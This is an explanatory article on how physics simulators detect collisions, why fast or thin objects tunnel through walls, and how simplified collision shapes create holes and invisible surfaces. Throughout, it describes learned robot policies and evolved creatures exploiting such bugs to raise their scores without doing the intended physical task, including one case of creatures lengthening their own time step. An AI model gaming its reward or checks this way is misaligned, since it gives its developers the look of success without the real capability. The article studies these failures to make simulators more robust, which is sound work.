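# Collision detection failures and tunneling in physics simulators, and how learned agents exploit them

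## How does a physics simulator decide that two objects are touching?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move under gravity, motor forces and collisions. Game studios use simulators to make their worlds feel solid. Robotics researchers use them to train control software, because a simulated robot costs nothing to break and can often run much faster than real time. Most simulators treat objects as rigid bodies, which don't change shape. Simulated bodies can overlap, so the simulator has to detect each collision and compute a force that keeps the bodies apart. If either step fails, objects can sink into one another, shoot off at high speed or pass through walls. Since the 1990s, researchers who evolve virtual creatures or train simulated robots have found that some of these creatures and robots come to rely on such failures to gain speed or finish a task in ways no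 physical body could.

Real objects are solid because their atoms repel each other at very short range. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing this repulsion directly is infeasible at the scale of a robot, so simulators reproduce the effects of contact without modeling the repulsion itself. It describes a typical simulator as having three routines. Rigid-body dynamics computes how bodies and joints would move if they touched nothing, collision detection finds where shapes meet or overlap, and contact dynamics computes the forces there.

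### One time step

A simulator advances its world by a fixed interval, the time step. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, report steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds in four robot benchmarks. Some simulators cut the step further, into substeps. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a simulator popular in robot learning, sets out the work of a single step in 26 stages. In outline:

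1. From the joint angles and positions at the end of the previous step, the simulator works out where every shape is.
2. A broad phase discards the pairs of shapes that are too far apart to touch.
3. A narrow phase measures the distance or the overlap between the shapes in each remaining pair.
4. The simulator writes every pair that touches, or comes within a set margin of touching, into a list of contacts.
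5. A solver computes the force at each contact on the list, taking gravity, motors and joints into account.
6. The simulator updates all velocities and moves every body to its new position.

Beker and colleagues give the rule that most simulators follow to update a body's motion at each step. With acceleration *a* and step length Δ*t*, the new velocity is *v*⁺ = *v* + *a*Δ*t*, and the new position is *x*⁺ = *x* + *v*⁺Δ*t*. The body jumps from *x* to *x*⁺, and the simulator ordinarily doesn't check the positions in between. It next tests for collisions at the start of the following step, using only the new positions. This is called discrete collision detection, and it usually registers a collision after the shapes already overlap.

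The delay can be even longer in Newton, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Its *Collisions* documentation describes a faster mode that runs collision detection once per frame and reuses the same list of contacts for all of that frame's substeps.

### From pairs to contacts

A scene with *n* shapes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred shapes make 4,950 pairs, too many to measure in detail hundreds of times per simulated second. The broad phase therefore puts a simple box around each shape, or each body, and keeps only the pairs whose boxes overlap. A common method, sweep and prune, sorts the boxes along a line and compares only those whose intervals on that line overlap. MuJoCo chooses the line along which the shapes are most spread out, so that fewer intervals overlap.

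The narrow phase then works on the collision geometry, the shapes that a simulator uses to test for contact. These are often simpler than the shapes it draws. MuJoCo, for instance, swaps a mesh that has dents for its convex hull, the smallest dent-free shape around it. For each pair that touches, the narrow phase produces a small record with three main entries:

- The contact point says where the force acts. MuJoCo puts it midway between the two surfaces.
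- The contact normal is an arrow of length one that gives the direction in which the surfaces push each other apart.
- The signed distance is positive when the shapes are apart, zero when they just touch and negative when they overlap.

The size of a negative distance is the penetration depth. Gao (2023), in *Efficient Incremental Penetration Depth Estimation between Convex Geometries*, defines it as the length of the shortest shift *d* that takes one shape *A* out of the other shape *B*:

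PD(*A*, *B*) = min ‖*d*‖ such that the interior of *A* + *d* does not meet *B*.

A mesh may have hundreds of thousands of triangles, but the solver in Newton uses only the contact records. A collision missing from those records produces no force.

### From an overlap to a push

In a simple example from Newton's documentation, a ball of radius 0.5 m starts with its centre 2 m above a flat floor, and the simulation advances in steps of 1/600 of a second. When the ball reaches the floor, it has fallen 1.5 m and is moving at about 5.4 m/s, or 9 mm per step. If a simulator tests only for overlap, the ball may be up to 9 mm inside the floor when the simulator first detects contact.

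Suppose that the centre is at a height of 0.495 m. The normal points straight up, the signed distance is 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005 m, and the penetration depth is 5 mm. MuJoCo turns these numbers into a target acceleration with the rule of a damped spring:

*a* = −*b*·*v* − *k*·*r*

Here *r* is the signed distance, *v* is the speed along the normal, and *b* and *k* set the damping and the stiffness. While the ball is falling, *v* is negative and the damping term slows it. If the ball is at rest at this depth and *k* is 2,500 per second squared, the damping term is zero and the spring term gives 12.5 m/s² upwards, so the ball starts to rise. MuJoCo applies a blend of this target acceleration and the acceleration the ball would have without the floor, so the push is a little softer. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes a more direct rule, which computes the force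 itself from the depth and rate of penetration and sets any negative result to zero, so that the floor can only push.

Neither rule depends on how the overlap arose, so a ball that fell into the floor gets the same push as one that a programmer placed there by mistake. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a robot benchmark that runs on MuJoCo. Objects were inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 mm deep, and MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s before any robot had touched them.

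Simulators differ in how hard they push overlapping objects apart. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps, while PhysX, Nvidia's engine, removes the overlap within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Zhou and colleagues compared the two by placing a simulated can in a basket at 300 poses with no robot present. PhysX, with the settings of the benchmark they were auditing, threw the can in 91% of the poses, compared with 5% for MuJoCo with its default settings. When they capped the separation speed in PhysX at 0.1 m/s, it did not throw the can in any pose.

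### Measuring distance and depth

For two balls, the signed distance is the distance between their centres minus the sum of their radii. For other convex shapes, most simulators use the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm (GJK), published in 1988, which reduces finding the distance between two shapes to finding the distance between one shape and one point.

Subtracting every point of a convex shape *B* from every point of a convex shape *A* gives a third convex shape, called the Minkowski difference. If *A* and *B* share a point, subtracting that point from itself gives zero, so the Minkowski difference contains the origin. The converse also holds, as *A Geometric Interpretation of the Boolean Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi Algorithm* (2015) states in a lemma. For two discs of radius 1, the Minkowski difference is a disc of radius 2 whose centre is as far from the origin as the two discs' centres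 are from each other. If those centres are 3 apart, the origin is outside the larger disc, 1 from its edge, and the gap between the two discs is also 1. If they are 1.5 apart, the origin is inside, 0.5 from the edge, and the penetration depth is also 0.5.

GJK needs only a support function, which returns the farthest point of a shape in a given direction, so it never builds the whole Minkowski difference. The farthest point of the difference in direction *d* is the farthest point of *A* along *d* minus the farthest point of *B* along −*d*. The algorithm starts with one such point and searches towards the origin for another. At each round it keeps a simplex (a point, line segment, triangle or tetrahedron) that lies as close to the origin as possible. If the tetrahedron encloses the origin, the shapes overlap. If no further point brings the simplex closer to the origin, the shapes are apart,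 and the remaining distance is the gap between them.

Once the shapes overlap, the minimum distance is zero however deep the overlap goes. *A Ray Intersection Algorithm for Fast Growth Distance Computation Between Convex Sets* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of relying on minimum distance, and adds that algorithms that find the depth are often slower. The usual choice is the Expanding Polytope Algorithm (EPA). It starts with the tetrahedron that GJK produces, picks the face nearest the origin, uses the support function to find a point beyond that face, and enlarges the solid to include it. It repeats this until the nearest face has practically reached the surface of the Minkowski difference. The distance from the origin to that face is the depth, and the face's direction gives the normal. Gao notes that an accurate answer may need a great many faces because the solid grows from within.

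Minkowski Portal Refinement (MPR) is a lighter alternative. In the version Gao describes, the algorithm casts a ray from the origin in a chosen direction and keeps a triangle, the "portal", that the ray passes through. Each round, it moves the portal outwards until the portal lies almost on the surface. The result is the depth along that ray, which equals the penetration depth only if the ray follows the shortest way out. MuJoCo uses GJK with EPA by default and keeps MPR as a legacy option, while Newton uses MPR for overlapping shapes and GJK for separated ones. All three algorithms assume convex shapes.

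MuJoCo's manual uses "CCD" for convex collision detection, the algorithms just described. Elsewhere, "CCD" commonly means continuous collision detection, which tests the whole motion during a step and finds the time of impact. A setting such as "nativeccd" therefore selects a way of measuring convex shapes, and switching it on does not by itself stop fast objects from passing through walls.

### Three kinds of failure

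Simulators sometimes miss a collision that would happen in the real world. In tunneling, a small, fast object is on one side of a thin wall at one time step and on the other side at the next, without overlapping the wall at either step. Because the simulator detects no contact, the solver applies no force to stop the object.

In other cases the simulator does list a contact, but with the wrong depth or direction. Beker and colleagues write that the quality of the contact points and normals strongly affects the resulting motion, especially near the sharp edges of meshes. They cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which was right in every test case. Even a correctly calculated contact can push an object the wrong way. If a ball has sunk more than halfway through a thin board, the shortest way out is on the far side, so the solver pushes the ball out through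 that side.

Zhou and colleagues traced a case in which PhysX computed the wrong overlap depth. A robot sets a can down in a basket and lets go. Within one step the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, though no part of the robot is touching it, and it flies out. Across 99 such events, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket. Removing that much overlap in one 4 ms step takes a speed of about 5.4 m/s. But in the 35 episodes they traced, the two pieces of geometry were a median of 15 mm apart. The error came from a fixed threshold in PhysX's version of GJK, which discards very small triangles as degenerate. The pieces of the thin basket wall were small enough to fall below it. They re-tested 20 of the false contacts with the smaller threshold from a later PhysX version, and all 20 disappeared.

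This error mostly made the robot fail episodes it should have passed, so it would not count as an exploit. But it sometimes helped the robot, because an ejected can may land back in the basket. One robot controller had 19 successful episodes that contained an ejection, and ten of them failed when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the separation slowed down.

Finally, the simulator never tests some pairs of shapes. MuJoCo skips shapes on the same body and, by default, shapes on two bodies that share a joint, because these would otherwise be in permanent contact. Users can exclude further pairs by name or by sorting shapes into groups. Newton has similar filters, plus a switch that turns off contact between parts of the same robot (self-collision). The geometry code never runs on an excluded pair, so the two shapes can overlap indefinitely. A shorter time step catches more of the collisions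 that a fast object would skip, but it would not have prevented the failure with the can, and it has no effect on pairs that a filter has removed.

### Why a search for high scores keeps the errors

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, to increase the total reward. Artificial evolution copies a population of designs with random changes, scores each with a fitness function, such as the distance a robot walks before it falls, and breeds from the best (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). Both methods compare behaviours by score alone, and the score comes from simulated positions and speeds, so a creature that a bad contact throws forward gets the same credit as one that walked. An error that occurs at random only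 adds noise, but if a certain movement reliably triggers it, the variants that make this movement score higher and become more common in the next round. This can happen without any variant representing the bug. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that people bring common sense about what is physically allowed, whereas an agent is bound only by the constraints that programmers implemented. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how far those constraints can depart from physics, although it used neural networks that imitate physics instead of a rigid-body engine. Policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside those networks, but in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulation.

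## When does a fast object pass through a thin one?

Take a ball of radius *r* that flies straight at a wall of thickness *w* with constant speed *v*, in a simulator that tests for overlap once per time step *h*. The ball and the wall begin to overlap when the ball's centre is still *r* short of the near face. They stop overlapping when the centre is *r* beyond the far face. Between those two points the centre travels a distance

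*L* = *w* + 2*r*.

The simulator tests only a row of positions along the ball's path, spaced *vh* apart. If *vh* is no larger than *L*, at least one of these positions falls inside the stretch and the simulator registers a contact. If *vh* is larger, two successive positions can fall on opposite sides of the stretch, and the ball has tunneled through the wall. When the ball's starting distance is random, the chance of a miss is

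P(miss) = 1 − *L*/(*vh*), for *vh* > *L*.

According to MuJoCo's manual, tunneling happens to fast or thin objects. In the formula, doubling *v* has the same effect as halving *L*, because only the ratio of *vh* to *L* matters. If the ball approaches at an angle, *v* is the part of its velocity perpendicular to the wall, so a grazing ball is less likely to get through than a head-on one at the same speed.

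If the ball has a radius of 10 mm and the wall is 5 mm thick, *L* is 25 mm. The ball moves at 3 m/s, which a falling object reaches after 46 cm. At 60 steps per second it moves 50 mm per step, so half of all balls pass through the wall without a contact. With a step of 2 ms it moves only 6 mm, and the simulator always detects the contact. Larger and faster objects have the same problem. *Troubleshooting physics issues*, a page in the manual of the free game engine Godot, gives the example of a vehicle at 360 km/h. At the engine's default of 60 steps per second, the vehicle moves about 1.67 m per step and can pass through small objects.

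Tunneling can be repeatable in a deterministic simulator, and training tends to keep repeatable errors. *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* (2018) notes that its simulator, PyBullet, is deterministic and adds no noise of its own. The same start and the same motor commands therefore produce the same sequence of positions every time. An agent whose ball hits the wall in the example could throw from 25 mm further back and get the ball through on every attempt.

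### Out of the far side

Even when the simulator registers a contact, the solver may push the ball out through the far side, as with the thin board mentioned earlier. If the centre has travelled a distance *s* since the first touch, the ball must move *s* to get back out or *L* − *s* to come out the far side. The second distance is shorter once the centre passes the middle of the wall, so a solver that takes the shorter way out pushes the ball through. ArtiSynth's *Contact and Collision*, from the manual of a simulator used in biomechanics, describes this as contact "established with the wrong side".

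In the example, the middle of the wall lies 12.5 mm into the 25 mm stretch. At 50 mm per step, a quarter of the balls first register a contact before the middle and stop there. Another quarter register it beyond the middle and come out at the back. Together with the half that register no contact, three balls in four end up behind the wall. The general formula is

P(through) = 1 − *L*/(2*vh*), for *vh* > *L*/2.

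Balls can therefore start coming out the far side at half the speed needed for a complete miss. At 60 steps per second, the two thresholds are 0.75 and 1.5 m/s. At exactly 1.5 m/s, the simulator registers every collision, but half of the balls still pass through, so checking the contact log for missing collisions would not reveal the problem.

For the same ball at 3 m/s, the outcomes depend on the time step as follows:

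| Time step | Movement per step | No contact | Out of the far side | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/60 s | 50 mm | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1/120 s | 25 mm | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/240 s | 12.5 mm | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 ms | 6 mm | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column assumes a hard contact that cancels the ball's approach within a single step. A soft contact lets the ball sink further. Suppose the contact follows the damped-spring rule from the ball-and-floor example, with the same stiffness of 2,500 per second squared and a damping of 100 per second, just enough to prevent a bounce. A ball arriving at 3 m/s would then need about 20 mm to stop. The middle of the wall is only 12.5 mm in, so the ball would go out of the back even with a 2 ms step. A short step guarantees that the simulator detects the ball in time, but the contact must also be stiff enough to stop the ball before it reaches the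 middle.

A thin wall can violently eject an object even when the object is moving slowly. In the basket case that Zhou and colleagues traced to a false contact in PhysX, the can moved less than 1 mm during the step when the deep overlap appeared, far too little to have caused it. When they switched to the later threshold inside the simulator, the number of episodes with such an event fell from 18 to 1 for the can and from 6 to 0 in a bowl-stacking task, both with a scripted controller. Comparing the movement per step with the reported depth is a quick way to distinguish excessive speed from a false contact.

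The shortest way out can also be the wrong one near a sharp edge. One of ArtiSynth's contact methods matches each vertex that has entered the other mesh with the nearest face. If the vertex has gone in deep, that face may be around the corner, and the vertex is then pushed sideways. The manual's suggestions include a smaller time step and a finer mesh.

### Planes and thin floors

Many simulators have a special shape for flat ground, the infinite plane, which is solid all the way down. NVIDIA's *PxPlaneGeometry* defines the PhysX version as a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Qt's *PlaneShape QML Type* documents a similar shape in a graphics toolkit and states that anything below the plane collides with it and gets pushed above it.

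In the formula, a plane has infinite *w*. An object that falls at 100 m/s may be 1.67 m underground when the simulator next tests it, but it still overlaps the plane, and the shortest way out always leads up. The object can sink in and shoot back out, but it can't pass through because the plane has no other side. Because a plane is flat and endless, it can't serve as a table top, a wall with a doorway or hilly terrain. PhysX allows planes only on objects that never move.

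Unlike a plane, a box floor has a far side. The one Newton's documentation gives as an alternative to the plane is 20 cm thick (a half-height of 0.1 m), so *L* for the 10 mm ball is 220 mm. With a plain overlap test at 60 steps per second, the floor can push the ball out through its underside above 6.6 m/s, which takes a drop of 2.2 m. The ball can pass through undetected above 13.2 m/s, after a drop of about 9 m. Objects that fall off a table stay well below these speeds, but a policy that throws things or launches itself upwards can exceed them.

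Floors made of triangles are the easiest to pass through, because they may consist of a surface with nothing behind it. Then *w* is zero and *L* is the ball's diameter, 20 mm, and at 3 m/s and 60 steps per second the chance of a miss rises to 60%. NVIDIA's *Geometry* warns that fast objects may tunnel through a height field, which stores terrain as a grid of heights, unless the user turns on continuous collision detection. PhysX extracts triangles from the grid and handles them with the same code as any other triangle mesh, and the surface has no thickness. MuJoCo instead builds a height field out of triangular prisms, which gives the terrain some depth.

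An object that gets through a thin floor usually keeps falling, since nothing below pushes it back. Catto's talk for game programmers, *Continuous Collision*, shows a ball falling out of the world this way.

### Swinging links and strong motors

The *v* in the formula is the speed of one surface relative to the other. If the wall in the example also moves towards the ball at 3 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 100 mm per step and the chance of a miss rises from 50% to 75%. Two objects that fly side by side at 100 m/s have a relative speed of zero, so they won't pass through each other. In PhysX, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, the main form of continuous collision detection becomes active only when the relative speed of two shapes exceeds a threshold for that pair.

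Rotation adds speed that the motion of a body's centre doesn't show. Catto gives an upper limit on how fast two shapes can approach each other:

closing speed ≤ *u* + |*ω*₁|*r*₁ + |*ω*₂|*r*₂

Here *u* is the speed at which the two centres approach each other along the line of shortest distance between the shapes, *ω* is each body's rate of rotation, and *r* is the distance from each body's centre to its farthest point. Long links have a large *r*, so their tips are most likely to pass through another object.

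Suppose a robot link 60 cm long and 20 mm thick swings around one end at 10 radians per second toward a fixed post 5 mm thick, so *L* is again 25 mm. If the post is 15 cm from the pivot, the part of the link that hits it moves 25 mm per step at 60 steps per second and can't skip it. The tip moves 100 mm per step, so it would pass through the post undetected three times in four. The middle of the link moves at only 3 m/s, so checking that speed alone would understate the risk.

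Tunneling also occurs in simulators that replace the physics engine with a trained neural network. In *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a network predicts how liquid particles move when a rigid container pushes them. When the researchers spun a jug much faster than in the training data, its wall jumped across particles between steps. The paper notes that conventional simulators reduce this problem with substeps and continuous collision detection, but that it is unclear how to build either into a learned simulator.

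A body can also gain the speed to tunnel within a single step. Most simulators move a body using its updated velocity, so an object at rest beside a thin wall can be on the other side one step later. Crossing the 25 mm stretch from rest in one step takes an acceleration of 90 m/s² (about nine times gravity) if the step is 1/60 s, and 6,250 m/s² if it is 2 ms. NVIDIA's manual describes how a joint or another collision can accelerate a body through an obstacle within one step, even with one of the engine's less compute-intensive protections switched on.

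A strong motor can push a part through a thin object even when the part moves slowly. In a soft contact, the contact force grows with the depth of the overlap, so a part under constant load comes to rest slightly inside the other object, where the force balances the load. MuJoCo's contacts behave this way by design. If that balance point lies beyond the middle of a thin shell, the contact normal flips as the part passes the middle. The contact then pushes in the same direction as the motor, and the part comes out at the back. PhysX lets users limit the impulse at a contact to make it feel soft, but according to its manual, bodies may then pass through each other.

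A shorter time step does little against steady pressure, because the overlap builds up over many steps and the simulator detects the contact at every one. A stiffer contact, a thicker shell or a weaker motor does help. Steady pushing may be an easier way for a learning agent to get through a wall than a fast throw, since the agent only has to keep pushing and success doesn't depend on where the tested positions fall.

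### Simple remedies and their limits

To stop every ball with hard contacts, the movement per step must not exceed half the stretch:

*vh* ≤ *w*/2 + *r*

Apart from the ball itself, the only things left to change are the wall's thickness, the ball's speed and the length of the time step.

To prevent tunneling at 60 steps per second and 3 m/s, the wall in the example would need a collision shape 80 mm thick instead of 5 mm. The extra thickness causes no problems under a floor, and Godot's manual recommends it for floors that the player can't get below. In a partition between two rooms, it would stick out 37.5 mm on each side, and objects would bounce off empty air. The manual also suggests enlarging the moving object's collision shape as it speeds up, but this too creates contacts where nothing visible touches.

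Robot learning projects use this remedy too. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) reports thickening the simulated paddle to keep the ball from penetrating it. The researchers had chosen a very short time step for the simulated cameras, but it slowed the simulation so much that the ball couldn't reach realistic speeds, so they raised the step to 0.01 s for training the policy. With a 40 mm table-tennis ball and a paddle 10 mm thick, *L* would be 50 mm, and at that step the simulator could miss the collision at closing speeds of 5 m/s or more.

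**Speed caps.** Catto observes that objects moving fast enough will still pass through a thicker floor, and suggests limiting their maximum speed as well. In a game, a cap works well against rare extremes. With the 5 mm wall at 60 steps per second, however, the cap would have to be 0.75 m/s, which any object reaches after falling 3 cm. A cap that low would spoil most tasks that involve dropping, throwing or swinging. Capping only the speed at which the solver separates overlapping shapes, one of the measures in NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide*, is more practical. It also prevents some later tunneling. The can that left its basket at 22 m/s moved 88 mm in each 4 ms step, far enough to skip another thin wall.

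**Shorter steps.** For the ball at 3 m/s, the condition gives a longest safe step of 1/240 s. *Affine Body Dynamics* (2022) notes that this is the default in Bullet, the engine behind PyBullet. *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* ran its physics at a high frequency to avoid missing collisions with the ball.

But every doubling of the speed halves the longest safe time step and doubles the number of steps to compute. Shorter steps don't necessarily take less work each. *Affine Body Dynamics* found no consistent reduction in work per step in Bullet, and suggests that shorter steps may expose Bullet to collisions that longer ones miss. NVIDIA's guide recommends a shorter step only if all its other adjustments fail. The programmer doesn't always control the step either, since some evolved creatures found ways to lengthen their own.

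Choosing one step length in advance is also hard. *CENIC* (2025) points out that a dropped object or a failed grasp causes unplanned fast motion. In one of its tests, a person steers a robot that drops a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, and objects can pass through the walls in simulators with a fixed step. *CENIC* varies the step to keep the estimated numerical error within bounds. This stopped objects from passing through the walls in the bin scene, and the simulation still ran at more than three times real time. Training often needs to run much faster than real time, and a fixed step may still require less computation there.

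### How often the simulator tests for collisions

So far, *h* has been both the interval at which the simulator moves objects and the interval at which it tests them for contact. These intervals differ in Newton's once-per-frame mode, which is common in scenes with detailed shapes, where collision detection takes a lot of computation. Newton's documentation also describes testing at every substep or every few substeps.

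Tunneling depends on the time between collision tests, *H*, so the miss condition becomes *vH* > *L*, whatever the length of a substep. Suppose a simulator runs 60 frames per second with ten substeps each, but tests for collisions only once per frame. A ball at 3 m/s then moves 5 mm per substep and 50 mm between tests. If it is just in front of the wall at the start of a frame and no contact is on the list, it moves through the wall over the following substeps without the solver applying any force. Half of the balls get through, just as they did without substeps. Testing at every second substep reduces the movement between tests to 10 mm, which is short enough to stop every ball.

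Running the two phases of collision detection at different rates takes less computation than running both at every substep. In the simulator that *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* (2023) describes, the broad phase runs once per step and the narrow phase runs at every substep. The narrow phase therefore still checks for contact at short intervals, but the boxes in the broad phase must be large enough to cover all movement during the full step.

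Newton's default settings also make tunneling less likely. Each shape has a "gap", an extra detection distance that is 0.1 m by default. The gaps of two shapes add up, so the simulator lists a contact when the shapes come within 0.2 m of each other. A contact listed before two objects touch is called a speculative contact. It stays on the list for the whole frame, so the solver can act on it as soon as the surfaces meet. At 60 frames per second, 0.2 m covers closing speeds up to 12 m/s, and the simulator would detect the ball in the example.

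Reducing both gaps to 1 cm to save computation lowers that limit to 1.2 m/s. Newton's troubleshooting advice for tunneling is to increase the gap or the number of substeps. If a simulation checks for collisions only once per frame, extra substeps don't change the list of contacts, so only a larger gap helps.

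## How do simplified shapes create holes and hidden obstacles?

According to *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), the collision geometry that a simulator tests is usually only a coarse approximation of the visual mesh it draws. Objects stop at an invisible surface where the approximation extends beyond the visual mesh, and they sink into or pass through something that looks solid where it leaves part of the mesh out. Neither error depends on speed, so a shorter time step doesn't help, and an agent can exploit the same hole repeatedly, even when moving slowly.

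Simulators simplify shapes because detailed ones take too long to test for collisions: two meshes of 10,000 triangles each make 100 million pairs of triangles. Most simulators can simplify shapes automatically, but *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* calls this a fallback because the algorithms are based only on an object's geometry, not its purpose. Careful suppliers make the collision mesh by hand. In *Factory*, an NVIDIA project on simulating robotic assembly, Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022) simplified the outside of their electrical connectors but kept the pins and holes that have to fit together.

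A user may not notice the difference. MuJoCo draws a mesh as supplied, dents included, and shows the hull it tests for collisions only when someone presses the H key in its viewer. Newton's function for simplifying meshes also replaces the drawn shape unless the user asks to keep the original for display, so the error is visible by default.

### Boxes, capsules and other primitives

Primitives are simple shapes such as spheres, boxes, cylinders and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). They take the least computation to test for collisions, but they can be smaller or larger than the real part. For example, a robot link might have a square cross-section, 60 mm on each side. A capsule of radius 30 mm fits inside the link and leaves its four long edges sticking out by 12 mm. When the link turns by 45 degrees, the real one is 85 mm wide, but the simulated one still fits through a 60 mm gap.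 A capsule of radius 42 mm encloses the whole link but adds 12 mm of extra collision volume on each flat side. A policy could use that extra volume to push objects the real link hasn't reached, or to brace against a wall from a short distance.

Newton can also replace a mesh with its bounding box or bounding sphere. A dinner plate's bounding sphere is a ball as wide as the plate, so the simulated plate can roll like a ball.

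Replacing one simple shape with another can change how an object behaves. A setting in NVIDIA's Omniverse software turns every cylinder in a scene into a convex mesh, which has flat sides. If the mesh had 32 sides, a can lying on its side would stay put on a slope of up to 5.6 degrees, where a round can would roll. An agent that has to leave a can on a tilted tray would find the task easier in simulation than in the real world.

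### A single convex hull

A convex hull contains every point of the original shape, so it can add volume but never remove it. For a cup 100 mm tall and 80 mm wide, with walls and a base 3 mm thick, the hull is a solid cylinder, and the real cup fills only 17% of it. A ball dropped into the cup stops at the rim, on the hull's invisible top surface. If a programmer places the ball inside the cup, it starts out deeply overlapping the hull, and the solver pushes it out.

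A hull makes tunneling less likely, since the ball now faces 80 mm of solid instead of a 3 mm wall. But it also supports objects where the real shape is open. If the reward depends only on the ball being above the cup's base, a policy could balance the ball on top of the hull, which covers the cup's opening. A table's hull fills the space between its legs, so a robot could move the table by pushing there.

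*I2CD* (2026) loaded meshes of 127 objects into four engines to measure how often the hull is the wrong shape. MuJoCo, PyBullet and PhysX use the hull of each mesh for collisions by default. A shape counted as preserved if the volume it shared with the original was at least 90% of the volume the two covered together. The hull failed this test for about 60% of the objects. In another of the paper's experiments, the same kind of hull failed 95 of 100 trials.

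The 60% may understate the problem, because a volume test can miss small holes. Drilling a hole 1 cm wide to the centre of a solid ball 10 cm across removes less than 1% of the ball's volume. The ball's hull would easily pass the test, even though it covers the hole and would block any peg.

The same cup can be open under one simulator setting and solid under another. Newton's own collision code accepts concave meshes, but Newton can also run MuJoCo's solver, which uses MuJoCo's collision detection by default. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* warns that MuJoCo then replaces concave meshes with their convex hulls, which changes the collision boundary.

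### Several convex pieces

To keep a cup open, MuJoCo's manual tells users to build it from several convex pieces attached to the same body. Finding the smallest exact set of pieces is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works, and practical exact methods tend to produce a great many small pieces. Most tools therefore accept pieces that are only nearly convex. Two of the best known are V-HACD, which many game engines use, and its newer rival CoACD, which Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Convex Decomposition for 3D Meshes with Collision-Aware Concavity and Tree Search*, introduced. Newton offers both. CoACD works like this:

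1. Measure how far a piece differs from its own convex hull. This is the piece's concavity.
2. If the concavity is below a threshold, keep the piece.
3. Otherwise, cut the piece in two with a plane and repeat the test on both halves.
4. At the end, merge neighbouring pieces if the result still passes.

The simulator then uses the hulls of the pieces, so whether a hole survives depends on how the algorithm measures concavity. V-HACD compares volumes, and the hole in the drilled ball would barely affect its measurement. HACD, an older method, compares surfaces and can instead miss a large cavity behind a thin wall. If the ball is a hollow shell with 3 mm walls and a 1 cm opening, its surface lies close to the surface of its hull, and HACD may fill the entire inside. *VisACD* (2026) also notes that surface-based methods struggle with holes and cavities.

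CoACD checks both. It defines concavity as

Concavity(*S*) = max(*H*_b, *H*_i)

where *H*_b is the largest distance from any point on one surface, either the shape's or its hull's, to the other surface. *H*_i is the same measure for points in the two interiors. For the drilled ball, *H*_b is 50 mm, the depth of the hole, while *H*_i is only 5 mm. For the hollow shell, *H*_b is about 5 mm and *H*_i is 47 mm, the distance from the centre to the wall. Taking the larger value catches both errors. Because *H*_i is slow to compute, CoACD in practice replaces it with a multiple of the radius of a ball that has the same volume as the added matter.

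Wei and colleagues suggest reading the threshold as the amount by which a shape may become thicker. A threshold of 5 mm would still let the algorithm fill a 1 cm hole in a thin plate, since no point in the hole is more than 5 mm from solid matter.

The CoACD paper compares its method with the two older ones on the V-HACD benchmark (61 shapes, mostly animals and people) and on PartNet-Mobility (2,346 indoor objects with moving parts). Each older method ran at fine settings. The worst piece of each result was scored with CoACD's concavity measure, and that score became CoACD's threshold.

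| Test shapes | Older method | Its pieces | Its score | CoACD's pieces | CoACD's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-HACD benchmark | HACD | 57.6 | 0.118 | 29.6 | 0.084 |
| V-HACD benchmark | V-HACD | 60.2 | 0.067 | 29.8 | 0.044 |
| PartNet-Mobility | HACD | 33.5 | 0.414 | 7.3 | 0.204 |
| PartNet-Mobility | V-HACD | 44.6 | 0.055 | 20.1 | 0.052 |

Lower scores are better. CoACD needed at most about half as many pieces as the older methods, which reduces the computation needed for collision tests. But the comparison used CoACD's own measure, and an average over thousands of objects can obscure a single filled hole that matters for a task.

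In a more informative experiment, they loaded 25 cabinets with 49 drawers into SAPIEN, a robot simulator, and trained a separate policy to open each drawer with a simulated robot arm. The policies opened 49% of the drawers with V-HACD's shapes and 80% with CoACD's. Even at a tiny threshold, V-HACD had filled the holes in the handles, so the gripper couldn't reach around the handles and slipped off. Each drawer got five training runs and counted as opened if any of them succeeded, so these figures measure how many drawers a policy could learn to open, not how reliably it opened them.

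*Real-IKEA* (2026) reports the same problem for furniture. To measure how far a collision shape swells beyond the visual mesh, it samples points on the collision surface and finds the distance from each to the nearest point on the visual mesh. Simple hulls showed large deviations, while CoACD, with hundreds of pieces per object, again let a robot hook a finger through a handle. Because all the sampled points lie on the collision surface, the measure records no error where the collision shape is missing a wall.

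Decomposing a shape into pieces can remove material as well as add it. *Scalable Real2Sim* (2025) warns that the pieces may overlap or leave gaps. A gap can let a thin finger or tool into an object that looks solid. Overlapping pieces of one body don't push each other apart, but they can produce contact points inside the object. Narang and colleagues note that contacts between pieces may have bad normals and cause snagging. A gripper could exploit this, since an object that snags on its fingers is harder to drop.

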